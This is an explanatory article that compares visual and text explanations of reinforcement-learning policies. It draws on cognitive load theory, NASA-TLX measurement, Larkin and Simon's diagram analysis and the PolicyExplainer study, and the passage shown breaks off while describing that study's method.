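# Visual and Text Explanations of Sequential Decision Policies: Which Takes Less Mental Effort?

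## Decision policies, their explanations and the measurement of mental effort

An agent that acts step by step, such as a robot that stacks boxes or a program that recommends drugs for a patient, follows a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent can meet. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns this rule by trial and error, and the result can be a table with thousands of entries or a neural network whose numbers people cannot interpret. People who supervise such an agent, or whose treatment depends on it, need an explanation of the policy that they can understand. Designers can provide one as text, pictures or a display that responds to questions.

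Visual and text explanations may not take the same effort to understand. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) argued in *Why?* that visual explanations can reduce the effort of understanding an agent, and they built an interactive display, PolicyExplainer, to make the case against long text. Most direct comparisons of the two forms date from 2019 to 2024. Their results are hard to judge without knowing what a policy contains and what researchers measure when they report "effort".

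### The Taxi grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a small problem that researchers still use to demonstrate new methods. A taxi moves on a 5 by 5 grid with walls between some squares. Four of the squares are named Red, Green, Yellow and Blue. A passenger waits at one of these four and wants a ride to one of them. The taxi's six actions are a move in each compass direction, Pickup and Putdown.

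A state is the situation at one step. Here it consists of the taxi's square (25 possibilities), the passenger's place (the four stops, or inside the taxi) and the destination (four), which gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward. Every action earns −1, a delivery earns a further +20, and an attempt to pick up or put down a passenger in the wrong place earns −10. A policy for this problem lists one action for each of the 500 states. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, from the first move to the drop-off.

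Suppose the taxi stands one square south of Red, where a passenger waits to go to Blue. The best trip takes one move to Red, a Pickup, seven moves to Blue and a Putdown. These ten actions cost 10 points, the delivery brings 20, and the trip is worth +10 in total. (Readers who compare figures across studies should know that Gymnasium's *Taxi*, a software version of the problem, gives +20 in place of the last −1, so that the same trip totals +11.)

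The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Where each action has only one possible outcome, as in this grid, the definition comes down to a short formula:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and π(s′) is the action that the policy assigns to s′. The factor γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. In the taxi problem it equals 1 and has no effect. Moving north from the starting square gives a reward of −1 and leaves a trip worth 11, so its Q-value is 10. Moving west runs the taxi into the edge of the grid, so it loses a point and stays where it is, for a Q-value of 9. Moving east or south takes the taxi one square further from the passenger, for a Q-value of 8.

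These four numbers justify the move north in a sense, but a newcomer can't learn from them why east is two points worse, or whether the taxi would still go north if the passenger wanted to go to Yellow.

### Kinds of explanation and the forms they take

A local explanation covers one decision in one state, for example that the taxi goes north because the passenger is waiting at Red, one square away. A contrastive explanation compares that decision with an alternative the reader had in mind. The taxi goes north rather than east, for instance, because moving east would add two steps to the trip. A global explanation describes behaviour across many states, such as that the taxi drives to the passenger, picks them up, drives to the destination and stops there. A global explanation of this policy can also state that the destination does not affect any move before the Pickup. Dietterich made this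 point for computational reasons, but it also helps a human reader.

The boundaries between these types of explanation are not sharp. Mishra and colleagues let people ask an agent "Why?", "Why not?" and "When?". Answering "Why?" requires a local explanation, and answering "Why not?" requires a contrastive one. Answering "When does the agent take this action?" falls between explaining one decision and explaining the whole policy, because the answer covers many states but only one action. For example, a reader who knows every state in which the taxi goes north does not yet know what it does in the other states.

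Any of these explanations can take several forms. A sentence states conditions and an action. A static diagram might show the grid with an arrow in each square. Such a grid covers only one passenger location and one destination, although it looks complete, so showing all 500 states takes 20 grids. An animation replays a trajectory, so the viewer sees what the taxi did but has to infer why. An interactive display lets the reader pick a state and ask about it, but the reader has to learn the controls first.

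Form and content are easy to confuse when comparing visual and text explanations. If the picture shows one grid and the text lists the conditions for all 20, any difference in effort may come from the amount of material. A fair test needs the two versions to be informationally equivalent, meaning that a reader can infer the same things from either one.

### Cognitive load theory

Most studies in this area take their account of mental effort from cognitive load theory, which comes from educational psychology. The theory starts from the fact that working memory, where people hold and combine information while they think, has a small, fixed capacity. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on that capacity, and mental effort is the capacity a person uses to meet the demand. Effort usually rises with load, but people can choose not to exert it. In *Development of NASA-TLX* (1988), Hart and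 Staveland similarly distinguished the demands a task imposes from the effort operators exert, which also depends on what they think others expect of them.

Cognitive load theory divides load into three parts. *Bridging Educational Theories of Cognitive Load to Visualization Design and Evaluation* (Cabouat, Ciccione and colleagues) explains these parts for readers of charts, and the explanation also applies to policies with little change.

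Intrinsic load comes from the number of connected pieces of content that a person must keep in mind at once to reach the learning goal. To see why the taxi goes north, a reader has to consider the taxi's square and the passenger's together, and to see why it takes a detour on the way to Blue, the reader also has to consider the walls and the destination. Prior knowledge lowers this load because experienced people treat several pieces as one. A child spells out the letters of "any", while an adult reads a single word. Similarly, someone who has worked with the taxi for a week will think "fetch the passenger" without going through the moves.

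Extraneous load comes from the way material is presented. A sentence with nine nested conditions adds to it, as does a colour key at the far end of the screen. Irrelevant detail also adds to it. If an explanation of a Pickup includes the destination, the reader has to process a fact that does not affect the decision.

Germane load is the effort people put into learning how the agent behaves. Many theorists now describe it as a shift of mental resources from decoding the material to understanding its content, rather than as a third load to add to the other two.

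In cognitive load theory, a change of presentation directly affects only extraneous load. Intrinsic load changes only when the reader learns more about the topic or the designer changes what the reader has to learn. If a diagram of a policy is easy because it leaves out half the conditions, the designer has changed what the reader has to learn, so the lower effort is not due to the visual format. Presentation can affect germane load indirectly, by freeing capacity that the reader may or may not use. The theory also implies that presentation matters most when the material already uses most of the reader's capacity. With a very simple policy, a clumsy format wastes some effort but leaves the reader enough capacity to understand the policy.

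A better presentation may not reduce total effort, because readers can put the effort they save back into the task. The results can then be confusing, as in an experiment by Cabouat and colleagues. They gave 34 volunteers two sets of climate maps with explanatory text, one as a single dense image and the other in three successive parts. On a nine-point scale, overall mental effort averaged 5.59 for the single image and 5.21 for the parts, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = .060). Ratings of extraneous load were significantly lower for the parts, by 0.88 points, while ratings of intrinsic and germane load did not differ significantly. The theory predicts this pattern, but the analysis of the separate loads was exploratory, the sample was small, and the volunteers took part online, unsupervised and unpaid.

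Researchers also disagree about whether the three loads can be measured separately. In 2008, DeLeeuw and Mayer compared three measures and presented the results as evidence that they can. The usual method is to ask people separately how difficult the content was (intrinsic), how difficult it was to learn with this material (extraneous) and how hard they concentrated (germane). This assumes that people can tell a hard topic from a bad explanation, which is hard to do for a newcomer who has seen only one explanation. Cabouat and colleagues, who used such questions themselves, concede that the field lacks reliable instruments for measuring the loads separately. *AI as Extraherics* (2024), a paper on AI tools that make people think harder, also notes that research on human-computer interaction has no standard way to measure cognitive load.

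The same paper describes a partial remedy by Gerjets and colleagues, who rewrote items from the most common workload questionnaire so that each matches a type of load.

### What the measures record and what they miss

That questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed it in the 1980s for pilots and other operators, and it is now used far beyond aviation. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that 522 papers used it at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, between 2006 and 2024, or 5.41% of everything published there.

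NASA describes two steps in its manual for the computer version of the Task Load Index. People first rate the task on six scales, each a line with 20 intervals that yields a number from 0 to 100. They then see the scale titles in pairs, 15 in all, and choose from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by 15.

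Suppose someone reads an explanation of the taxi's move north, understands it and answers as follows (the figures are invented):

| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, remembering, searching | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, controlling | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Performance | Own success, from good (0) to poor (100) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
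| Effort | How hard they had to work | 35 | 4 | 140 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | 15 | 3 | 45 |

The products add up to 455, and dividing by 15 gives a weighted score of 30.3. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives a "raw" score of 22.5 for the same person. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 studies that compared the two methods and found the raw score sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive. She advised that users could choose either method. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), on the questionnaire's use in visualization research, favours the full version because it offers more insight without placing an unreasonable burden on participants. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* challenges both methods by questioning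 whether the ratings' level of measurement allows them to be meaningfully added and averaged.

For studies of explanations, the mixture of scales is a more immediate problem. Reading involves almost no physical demand, yet that scale counts for a sixth of the raw score. The score can also change when mental demand does not. *Gamifying XAI* (2024) compared a game-like explanation system with a plain one and reports a lower raw score for the game-like system (3.833 against 4.667, not significant). Median mental demand was 5 for both, and only the medians for time pressure, performance, effort and frustration differed. A reader who saw only the overall score might conclude that the game made the explanation easier to think through, which the ratings do not support.

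The order of tasks can also affect ratings. Hart warns that an experience just before a task can influence how people rate it, and that people adjust how much of a scale they use to fit what they encounter in the experiment. A paragraph may therefore receive a higher effort rating after a neat diagram than it would alone. There is also no agreed point at which a score becomes too high, so a score of 30 means little except in comparison with another from a similar setting. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theoretical and methodological issues around such measurement.

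Paas, an educational psychologist, proposed a much simpler measure, a single question about invested mental effort with nine answers from "very, very low" to "very, very high". The question takes seconds to answer and does not interrupt the task, and Cabouat and colleagues cite work in which such ratings correlate with recordings of brain activity. However, the rating does not show what the effort went into. Someone who struggled to read a colour key and someone who was working out how the agent plans could both answer 7.

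Measuring completion time avoids self-report, but it requires controlled conditions. In the climate-map study, participants took 55 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 34, and the researchers excluded one recorded time of 545 minutes. Some people had evidently left and come back. Even in a quiet laboratory, participants may take a long time because they are confused or because they are interested.

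Abandoned trials also distort response times. When participants give up on the harder trials, as some did with the text explanations in the tests by Mishra and colleagues, their short times lower the average. Excluding those trials doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining ones come from easier items and more patient people. The share of abandoned trials is itself a measure of effort, and arguably a better one than mean time, although people also quit because they are bored or have nothing at stake.

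Two other measures are meant to record load as it occurs. The first is a secondary task, in which the participant does a simple second job while reading, such as pressing a key at every tone. Slow responses suggest that the explanation leaves little spare capacity. However, the tones disturb the reading, and a participant who has stopped reading will respond very quickly. The second measure is pupil size, which requires no extra task because pupils widen under mental effort and an eye tracker can record the change. Pupils also narrow in bright light, and a white page of text sends more light to the eye than a dark map. Studies that compare text with pictures therefore have to equalise brightness before they can treat pupil size as evidence of effort.

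### Felt effort is not understanding

People discussing explanations tend to conflate four outcomes: how hard the task felt, how long it took, which version participants liked and whether they can now predict the agent. Researchers call the last one simulatability, and they test it by showing participants a state that the explanation did not cover and asking what the agent will do. For example, if the taxi is at Red with the passenger on board and the destination is Yellow, directly below, the correct answer is south. Someone who picks at random among the six actions will be right one time in six, but people who use common sense about taxis will do much better, so the test also needs a group that saw no explanation.

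People can report low effort whether they pass or fail such a test. Suppose a second person chooses the same weights as the person in the table but gives up reading after the first line. They rate mental demand at 25, physical demand at 5, temporal demand at 20 and effort at 10, because they did little thinking. They rate performance at 85, towards the poor end of the scale, and frustration at 55. Their weighted score is 455 divided by 15, or 30.3, the same as that of the first person, who understood the explanation.

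In this case the difference shows in the separate ratings and in the raw score, which rises to 33.3 for the person who quit. But this depends on the person knowing that they failed, because the performance scale records how successful people think they were. According to NASA's own instructions, some people also infer a low workload from a good performance. Someone who glances at an attractive diagram, draws the wrong conclusion and feels satisfied will report good performance, little effort and no frustration. Distinguishing this person from one who understood the diagram requires a prediction test, because the questionnaire cannot do it.

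Hart points out that people may do well on a difficult task only with a very high workload, so an explanation that feels laborious can still teach a great deal. Preference is a weak guide to both effort and understanding. In the study by Cabouat and colleagues, 20 people preferred the maps in parts and six preferred the single image, although the difference in overall effort was not significant. A correct prediction shows that a person understands the policy only in the states that the test covers. If the explanation has low fidelity, meaning that it departs from what the policy does, a person can master it and still predict the policy's actions incorrectly in the states where the two differ.

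Researchers disagree about whether to explain policies with pictures or text. Some favour pictures, arguing that they spare readers the searching and remembering that long text requires. Others favour text, arguing that a few well-chosen sentences can be as easy to understand as a picture and require no training in reading charts. A third group thinks the better form depends on the question and on what the reader already knows. A fourth warns that a picture can feel easy to understand but still leave people with a false idea of what the agent will do.

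## Why a picture could take less effort than a paragraph

The best argument for pictures is that readers can get the same information from a picture with less work than from text. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, gave this argument its standard form. They specified, step by step, how a problem solver would work from a list of sentences and from a diagram, and counted what the solver would have to look at in each case.

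### Search, recognition and inference

For one passenger location and one destination, a list of 25 sentences about the taxi's squares and a grid with 25 arrows can contain the same information. Larkin and Simon call such representations informationally equivalent. They call them computationally equivalent if any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is just as quick and easy to draw from the other. Advocates of pictures claim that the list and the grid are not computationally equivalent.

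A picture could take less effort because the reader has less searching to do. A reader who looks at one location in a diagram gets everything there at once, whereas each item in a list is next to only the ones before and after it. Suppose the passenger is on board at Red and wants to go to Blue. If the 25 sentences are in random order, a reader goes through 13 of them on average to find the taxi's next move. The trip takes seven moves, so following it to Blue means reading about 91 sentences. On the grid, the reader follows seven arrows, each of which leads to the next. Sorting the sentences by row and column would also shorten the search a good deal.

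Larkin and Simon's example is a problem with two weights, three pulleys and some ropes, in which the solver has to work out how heavy the second weight must be to balance the first. The solution takes seven inferences whether the problem is presented in sentences or as a diagram. To count the searching between inferences in the sentence version, they assumed a solver who checks newly derived values first and then goes through the sentences in order. This solver examines 138 items. The last inference alone requires 31, because the solver has to find the two ropes that hold the second weight, find their tensions, and check that no other rope holds it. In the diagram, both ropes meet at the weight. The solver never has more than two neighbouring places to look at next, and occasionally picks the wrong one but finds out immediately.

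The pulleys also show how a display can serve as external memory. Someone working from sentences has to either remember one rope's tension while looking for the sentence about the next rope, or write it at the end of the list and find it again later. On a diagram, they can write the tension beside the rope, where they will be looking when they need it. In terms of cognitive load theory, this lowers extraneous load, because the reader no longer uses working memory to store intermediate results.

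Besides searching for information, a reader has to recognise that it is relevant. Larkin and Simon illustrate this with a geometry problem about two triangles, whose wording mentions hardly any of the angles and line segments that the proof needs. In the sentence version, they had to add 40 of these before they could apply the rules of geometry, which then added only five more. Anyone who draws the figure can see the angles and segments. Similarly, someone who looks at a grid of arrows may notice that every path leads to the passenger, which none of the 25 sentences states.

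The final step, inference, hardly differed between the two forms: the solver needed seven inferences for the pulleys and four for the triangles in both. On this account, a diagram of a policy should help people find what the agent does in a state more than it helps them reason about why that action is good.

Pulleys, triangles and the taxi's grid exist in space, but a policy for prescribing drugs does not. Larkin and Simon also looked at "artificial" diagrams, in which position stands for something non-spatial, such as price and quantity in a graph of supply and demand. They argued that these diagrams have the same advantages, since a reader can see where two curves cross without calculating anything. A drawn decision tree is also an artificial diagram.

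The argument has two weak points, both of which Larkin and Simon acknowledge in some form. First, the number 138 comes from a model of search, not from timing people. Human readers skim and remember roughly where they saw something. They also turn text into pictures, and everyone Larkin and Simon observed with the pulley problem drew a sketch. Second, Larkin and Simon assume in their model that seeing the angles in a diagram takes essentially no effort.

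A diagram saves work only for people who know how to use it. A chess expert sees an open file, a line of empty squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner sees only separate empty squares. Physics students who have not learned to draw conclusions from diagrams find them largely useless, and Larkin and Simon suggest this is why professors complain that students refuse to draw them. Cheng, Lowe and Scaife write in *Diagrammatic Representations in Cognitive Science* that children and adults often understand textbook pictures of natural cycles only superficially. These pictures combine drawings and text with arrows, lines and boxes. Diagrams of policies use the same arrows and boxes, so their designers can't assume that a newcomer will read them as intended.

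### Counting the conditions in a decision tree

A decision tree makes the possible saving easy to calculate. The reader answers a yes-or-no question about the state, follows the matching branch to the next question, and continues until they reach an action. A complete tree of depth three has 7 questions (one at the top, two below it and four below those) and 8 outcomes, but the reader answers only three questions to reach an action.

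Suppose such a tree describes a warehouse robot's policy. A designer could write the same policy as eight rules, one for each outcome, such as "If the battery is low, the robot is carrying a box and the aisle is blocked, put the box down." Each rule has three conditions, so the list has 24. The tree has only 7 tests because it states each one once. The list repeats the top test in all eight rules, each second-level test in four and each third-level test in two.

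A reader who wants to know what the robot will do in one state goes down the list, reading each rule in full until one fits. If each rule is equally likely to be the one that fits, they read (1 + 2 + … + 8) / 8 = 4.5 rules on average, or 13.5 conditions, compared with 3 tests on the tree.

For a complete tree of depth d, the list has 2^d rules with d conditions each. The reader goes through (2^d + 1)/2 of these rules on average, so the tree reduces the number of conditions to read by the same factor, which is 4.5 at depth three and 16.5 at depth five.

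| | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in the tree | 7 | 31 | 2^d − 1 |
| Outcomes, or rules in the list | 8 | 32 | 2^d |
| Conditions in the list | 24 | 160 | d · 2^d |
| Average conditions read, each rule whole | 13.5 | 82.5 | d(2^d + 1)/2 |
| Average conditions read, stopping at the first false one | 8.5 | 33.5 | 2^d + d/2 − 1 |
| Tests followed on the tree | 3 | 5 | d |

The fifth row of figures assumes that readers abandon a rule at its first false condition, since few people would read the rest. Suppose the rules and their conditions follow the order of the tree. Half the time, the right rule is in the second half of the list, and the reader first rejects four rules after one condition each. Half the time, they reject two rules after two conditions each, and half the time they reject one rule after three. On average, the reader checks (4 + 4 + 3)/2 = 5.5 conditions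 in the rejected rules, plus the three in the rule that fits.

The gap can shrink further when some outcomes are more common than others. If the first rule covers 80% of cases and the other seven share the rest equally, a reader who reads each rule in full before moving to the next needs 1.8 rules on average, or 5.4 conditions. That is still more than the tree requires, but less than twice as many. These figures measure steps rather than time, and they exclude the effort of following a branch.

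### How much of the saving comes from organisation

A list of separate rules is a weak opponent for a picture, because nobody has to write a policy that way. Half of the robot's policy could read as follows, and the other half would have the same layout:

```
If the battery is low:
    If the robot is carrying a box:
        If the aisle is blocked, put the box down.
        Otherwise, deliver the box.
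    Otherwise:
        If the charger is free, drive to it.
        Otherwise, wait.
```

The whole text has 7 tests, and a reader with one state in mind follows 3 of them, just as on the drawn tree. By this count, the drop from 13.5 conditions to 3 comes entirely from how the designer organised the rules, not from the drawing. Larkin and Simon allow for this, noting that an outline can reflect hierarchical relations.

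Readers of nested text still have to find the right "Otherwise" when a test fails, and in a long policy it may be many lines down. Indentation helps them find it. In *Indentation in Source Code* (2023), Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues measured how much it helps. They showed ten students and ten professional developers short programs made of simple if-statements, some indented and some not, and asked what each would print. Participants took 48 seconds on average to answer correctly with indentation and 134 seconds without it. On NASA-TLX scales from 1 to 20, they rated mental demand at 5.33 with indentation and 12.22 without, and effort at 4.9 and 11.52.

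The times also fit the search argument. With indented programs, readers took 39 seconds when a false condition let them skip whole blocks and 60 seconds when they had to check every condition. Without indentation, they took about 145 seconds in both cases, presumably because they could not see where a block ended and had to read through it.

This is strong evidence that layout alone can save a lot of effort, but the size of the effect may be specific to this experiment. Morzeck and colleagues used artificial programs to isolate indentation, and expect smaller effects in real code. Of the nine earlier publications they found on the subject, five reported no effect. In one of the five, *Indentation*, Bauer and colleagues (2019) varied the depth of indentation and found that it changed neither the time students needed nor how many answers they got right. Morzeck and colleagues suspect that many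 earlier experiments missed the effect of layout because their harder programs made results vary too much.

Advocates of pictures could reasonably claim the indentation result as support, since indentation uses position on the page to show which lines belong together. But "picture or text" is then the wrong way to divide the options, because an outline shares its most useful property with a diagram. To show that a drawn tree saves effort, a study has to compare it with well-organised text.

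Older research on programming also suggests that the best organisation depends on what the reader wants to know. In *Conditional program statements and their comprehensibility to professional programmers*, Green (1977) gave programmers two tasks. The first was to find the action that results from known conditions, and the second was to find the conditions that lead to a known action. According to Vessey and Weber's review of the results in *Conditional Statements and Program Coding* (1982), programmers did the first task slightly faster with nested text than with text in which the reader jumps to labelled lines. They did the second task fastest with nested text that repeated each condition in negative form ("if the battery is not low") where other versions had only "otherwise".

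So the repetition that makes a list of rules long also helps the reader, because someone who asks when the robot puts down a box can find all three conditions in one rule, next to the action. Vessey and Weber object that the nested texts were indented and the text with jumps was not, so nobody can tell whether nesting or indentation made nested text faster. Their objection does not affect the comparison between the two nested versions, since both were indented. Green later concluded in *Ifs and thens* that visible cues to a program's structure matter much more than whether its conditions are nested.

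### Adding pictures to words

Advocates of visual explanations also draw on educational research, especially psychologist Richard Mayer's multimedia principle that people learn better from words and pictures than from words alone. Cabouat and colleagues connect this principle with Paivio's dual-coding theory, in which people process words and images in two separate but linked systems and can use both systems when they get words and pictures together.

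*VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a display that explains an agent's plans, uses this principle to argue for visual explanations. It cites a book by Clark and Mayer, in which adding pictures to written instructions improved students' test performance by a median of 89%. Students answered about 65% of questions correctly after words and pictures, compared with less than 40% after words alone. The 89% is a relative gain, such as a rise from 35 to 66 correct answers out of 100.

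These are large effects on learning, not on mental effort. A student could score higher because the pictures made the material easier, or because they made it interesting enough to work harder on. The results also don't show whether both versions contained the same information or the pictures added some.

More importantly, both groups of students had the words, so the comparison supports adding a diagram to a written explanation of a policy, but not replacing the explanation with a diagram. To test replacement, researchers would need a third group with only the pictures. To compare effort, they would also have to measure workload in all three groups.

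For a long time, researchers were also unsure why pictures help. In *External Cognition*, Scaife and Rogers quote a 1992 complaint that many studies had shown that pictures help people understand text, but nobody had a clear idea of the mental processes behind it. They thought the complaint applied equally to any learning or problem solving with graphics.

Combining words and pictures can also create work that neither would cause alone. Cognitive load theorists describe a split-attention effect, which occurs when a picture and a text make sense only together but are far apart, so the reader has to hold part of one in mind while searching the other. Suppose a designer replaces the seven tests in the robot's tree with the letters A to G and explains the letters in an unordered key at the bottom of the page. A reader still follows three tests but now has to look up each one in the key, reading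 four entries on average. That makes 12 entries, nearly as many as the 13.5 conditions in the list of rules. The picture loses the advantage Larkin and Simon described because facts that belong together are no longer in one place.

The remedy is to write each test at its branch. *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 98 publications on text in data visualisation, quotes the same advice from Edward Tufte, a writer on statistical graphics, who wanted captions and legends inside the graphic so that the eye need not dart back and forth. The survey also cites research in which chart viewers spent most of their time on the text, especially the title, and more of them took the main message from the title than from the data. When a labelled diagram of a policy is easy to understand, the labels may therefore be much of the reason.

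But designers can't simply add more text, because of what the same theorists call the redundancy effect. If a reader can understand the labelled tree on its own, a paragraph that repeats all eight outcomes only adds reading. The reader also has to check that the paragraph and the tree agree, and this effort counts as extraneous load.

Whether a text is redundant depends on who is reading. Cabouat and colleagues describe a related principle, expertise reversal, in which guidance that helps novices can hinder more advanced learners. Someone who has never seen a decision tree may need the paragraph to understand the branches, while the engineer who built the robot would be better off without it.

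## PolicyExplainer's test against long text explanations

Mishra and colleagues tested a visual explanation of a policy, called PolicyExplainer, on people. It fits a decision tree to the policy and draws one branch of it as a coloured line. They compared it with a program that answers questions in text and lists every condition that applies. The comparison is similar to the one between the warehouse robot's tree and its list of rules, but this time people read both versions, and the researchers recorded how long readers took and how hard they found it. The paper first appeared in 2021 and came out in a conference volume in 2022.

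### A sentence that lists every condition

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed the text method for people who work alongside robots. They argue that even co-workers who can inspect a robot's code may not find the behaviour that concerns them, especially if the robot learned that behaviour from data. Their method works for hand-written rules, tables of Q-values and neural networks.

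A person chooses a question with a fixed pattern, such as "When do you …?" or "Why didn't you …?", and fills in an action. The program collects the states in which the policy takes that action and describes each state with predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "the passenger is on board". The designer chooses the predicates in advance and writes a phrase for each.

The program now has a table of trues and falses with one row for every state, which is far too long to read. It shortens the table with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas. The algorithm merges rows that differ in only one predicate. Suppose the taxi goes south from some square when the passenger is waiting at Yellow, whether or not the destination is Blue. The table has a row for each case, and the algorithm merges them into one row that leaves out the destination.

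Repeated merging leaves a formula made of groups of conditions, with "and" within each group and "or" between groups. The program replaces each predicate with the designer's phrase for it and puts the result into a sentence. For a "Why didn't you …?" question, it compares the current state with similar states in which the policy takes the action the user asked about, and reports the differences.

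Among the states the program has observed, the reduced formula is still true wherever the agent takes the action and false everywhere else. But a complete answer has to include every reason for the action, however rare, so the sentence becomes very long when an agent does the same thing for many unrelated reasons.

### One branch of a tree, drawn as a flow

PolicyExplainer also starts from a list of states and the action the policy takes in each. It produces a decision tree for the whole policy rather than a formula for one action. Each test in the tree compares one feature of the state with a threshold, for example whether the taxi's row number is below 2.

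Mishra and colleagues let the tree overfit, meaning that it memorises its training examples. Overfitting normally causes mistakes on new cases, but here the examples include every state the program has to explain. The researchers report a fidelity of at least 99% in each of their three test problems. At 99%, a tree could give the wrong action in 5 of the taxi's 500 states and in 103 of the 10,368 states in StackBot, a box-collecting problem.

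The tree gives answers to three questions:

- **"Why?"** The program follows the tests from the top of the tree to the outcome for the current state. It merges tests of the same feature into one range and leaves out features that the path never tests. The remaining conditions are the explanation.
- **"Why not?"** The program looks for the nearest state in which the policy takes the action the user had in mind. It shows the rule for that state next to the rule for the current one.
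- **"When?"** The program finds all outcomes of the tree with the action in question, ranks them by the number of states they cover and shows the rules for the top three.

PolicyExplainer draws a rule by giving each feature a horizontal dotted line, with the feature's name in a box and the relevant values on the line. A coloured band, the "flow", crosses the lines of the features that matter. Its colour stands for the action, and its thickness at each point shows how many states satisfy the conditions so far. A pie chart above the drawing shows how many states the complete rule covers.

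The drawing goes back to *A Graphical Filter/Flow Representation of Boolean Queries* (1993), in which Young and Shneiderman drew a query as water running through filters to help people search databases without writing logical expressions. Filters on the same stream meant "and", and a fork in the stream meant "or".

Mishra and colleagues kept the first convention and changed the second. In PolicyExplainer, a fork appears only in answers to "Why not?", where the two branches stand for the two actions. A single flow therefore cannot show "or", the connective that makes the text version long. If an action has several separate reasons, the program either shows the one that applies to the current state or lets the user switch between the three most common ones.

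PolicyExplainer deliberately gives fewer reasons than the long text explanations. Before designing the display, the researchers consulted three experts in reinforcement learning and read recent papers, and one of the requirements they set was to avoid overloading users with every possible condition. PolicyExplainer therefore changes both the number of reasons and their format, since it draws them instead of writing them out.

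### The same taxi question in both forms

Mishra and colleagues demonstrate their display with the taxi's "State 31", in which the passenger and the destination are both below the taxi. In Gymnasium's numbering, the taxi is in the top row, one square to the right of Red. The passenger is waiting at Yellow, in the bottom left corner, and wants to go to Blue. The policy moves the taxi south, and the user asks why.

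The answers below are reconstructions, since the exact wording depends on the predicates, on the tree and on how the policy settles ties. They assume that the taxi goes south whenever no other move is better. Under that assumption it goes south in 180 of the 500 states, and a text that covers all of them could read like this:

> I move south when the passenger is waiting at Yellow or Blue and I am in the top two rows, or when the passenger is waiting at Red and I am in the top two rows to the right of the wall, or when the passenger is waiting at Green and I am in the top two rows to the left of the wall, or when the passenger is waiting at Yellow and I am in the left-hand column in the third or fourth row, or when the passenger is waiting at Blue and I am in the two right-hand columns in the third or fourth row, or when the passenger is on board for Yellow or Blue and I am in the top two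 rows, or when the passenger is on board for Red and I am in the top two rows to the right of the wall, or when the passenger is on board for Green and I am in the top two rows to the left of the wall, or when the passenger is on board for Yellow and I am in the left-hand column in the third or fourth row, or when the passenger is on board for Blue and I am in the two right-hand columns in the third or fourth row.

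This explanation is 217 words long, and only the first of its ten clauses applies to State 31. The wording is also fairly easy to read, because predicates like "the top two rows" group several squares. The sentence would be even longer if it used a predicate for each row and column. Adding a predicate for whether the taxi's next stop is to collect the passenger or drop them off would reduce the ten clauses to five.

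Suppose the visual answer shows a path through the tree with three tests. Gymnasium numbers the rows from 0 at the top and codes the passenger's location as 0 for Red, 1 for Green, 2 for Yellow, 3 for Blue and 4 for inside the taxi.

| Test on the path | Result in State 31 | Passenger's location so far | Taxi's row so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the location code below 4? | Yes | 0 to 3 | Any |
| Is the row below 2? | Yes | 0 to 3 | 0 or 1 |
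| Is the location code below 2? | No | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 |

The first and third tests concern the same feature, so the program combines them. The resulting rule applies when the passenger is waiting at Yellow or Blue and the taxi is in one of the top two rows. On the screen, a band in the colour for "south" crosses the lines for the taxi's row and the passenger's location but skips those for the taxi's column and the destination. The pie chart shows that the rule covers 80 of the 500 states, and a label shows the taxi's current subgoal, picking up the passenger.

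One student remarked that the agent considers only its own position and the passenger's before the pickup, and takes the destination into account afterwards, much as a person would. Dietterich used this general fact about the taxi's policy to simplify learning, and the student inferred it from explanations of single decisions.

But the first 20 words of the long text contain the same rule as the drawing, so a program that printed only those words would give readers the same two conditions. Most of the difference between the two answers comes from explaining one state instead of all 180.

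For a "When?" question, that choice leaves out some states. If the outcomes of the tree match the clauses above, the three largest rules for "south" cover 80, 24 and 20 states, or 124 of the 180 (69%). The three flows omit the other 56, which include every case in which the taxi is in the third or fourth row, while the long text covers them all.

"Why not?" raises a different problem, because the explanation can depend on the order in which the designer numbered the stops. PolicyExplainer measures how near two states are by the Euclidean distance between their features. Suppose the user asks why the taxi does not go west in State 31. With Gymnasium's codes, two states in which it does go west are equally near, at a distance of 2. In one, the taxi is two rows further down. In the other, the taxi is in the same place, but the passenger is at Red (code 0) instead of Yellow (code 2).

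In State 31, west is just as good as south, but neither comparison would show this. Either move starts a five-move route to Yellow and leads to a total reward of 6. North and east, where the taxi runs into the edge of the grid or a wall, are worth 5. The policy has to pick either west or south, and a pair of rules makes it look as if there were a reason for the choice. A user could find the tie in another panel of PolicyExplainer, which shows the Q-value of each action. One student did something similar in another state, and remarked that two moves had equal values because both would finish the trip in the same number of steps.

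### How the researchers compared them

Mishra and colleagues recruited ten computer science graduate students at Arizona State University, seven men and three women with an average age of 24.6. Some knew about machine learning, but all reported little or no experience with reinforcement learning. For the text condition, the researchers adapted Hayes and Shah's published code to answer the same three questions and added a simple interface.

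Each student used both interfaces. The researchers counterbalanced the order so that practice and fatigue would not favour either one, and varied which states appeared in which interface. Before each half, the students received hands-on training and could try things out until they felt comfortable.

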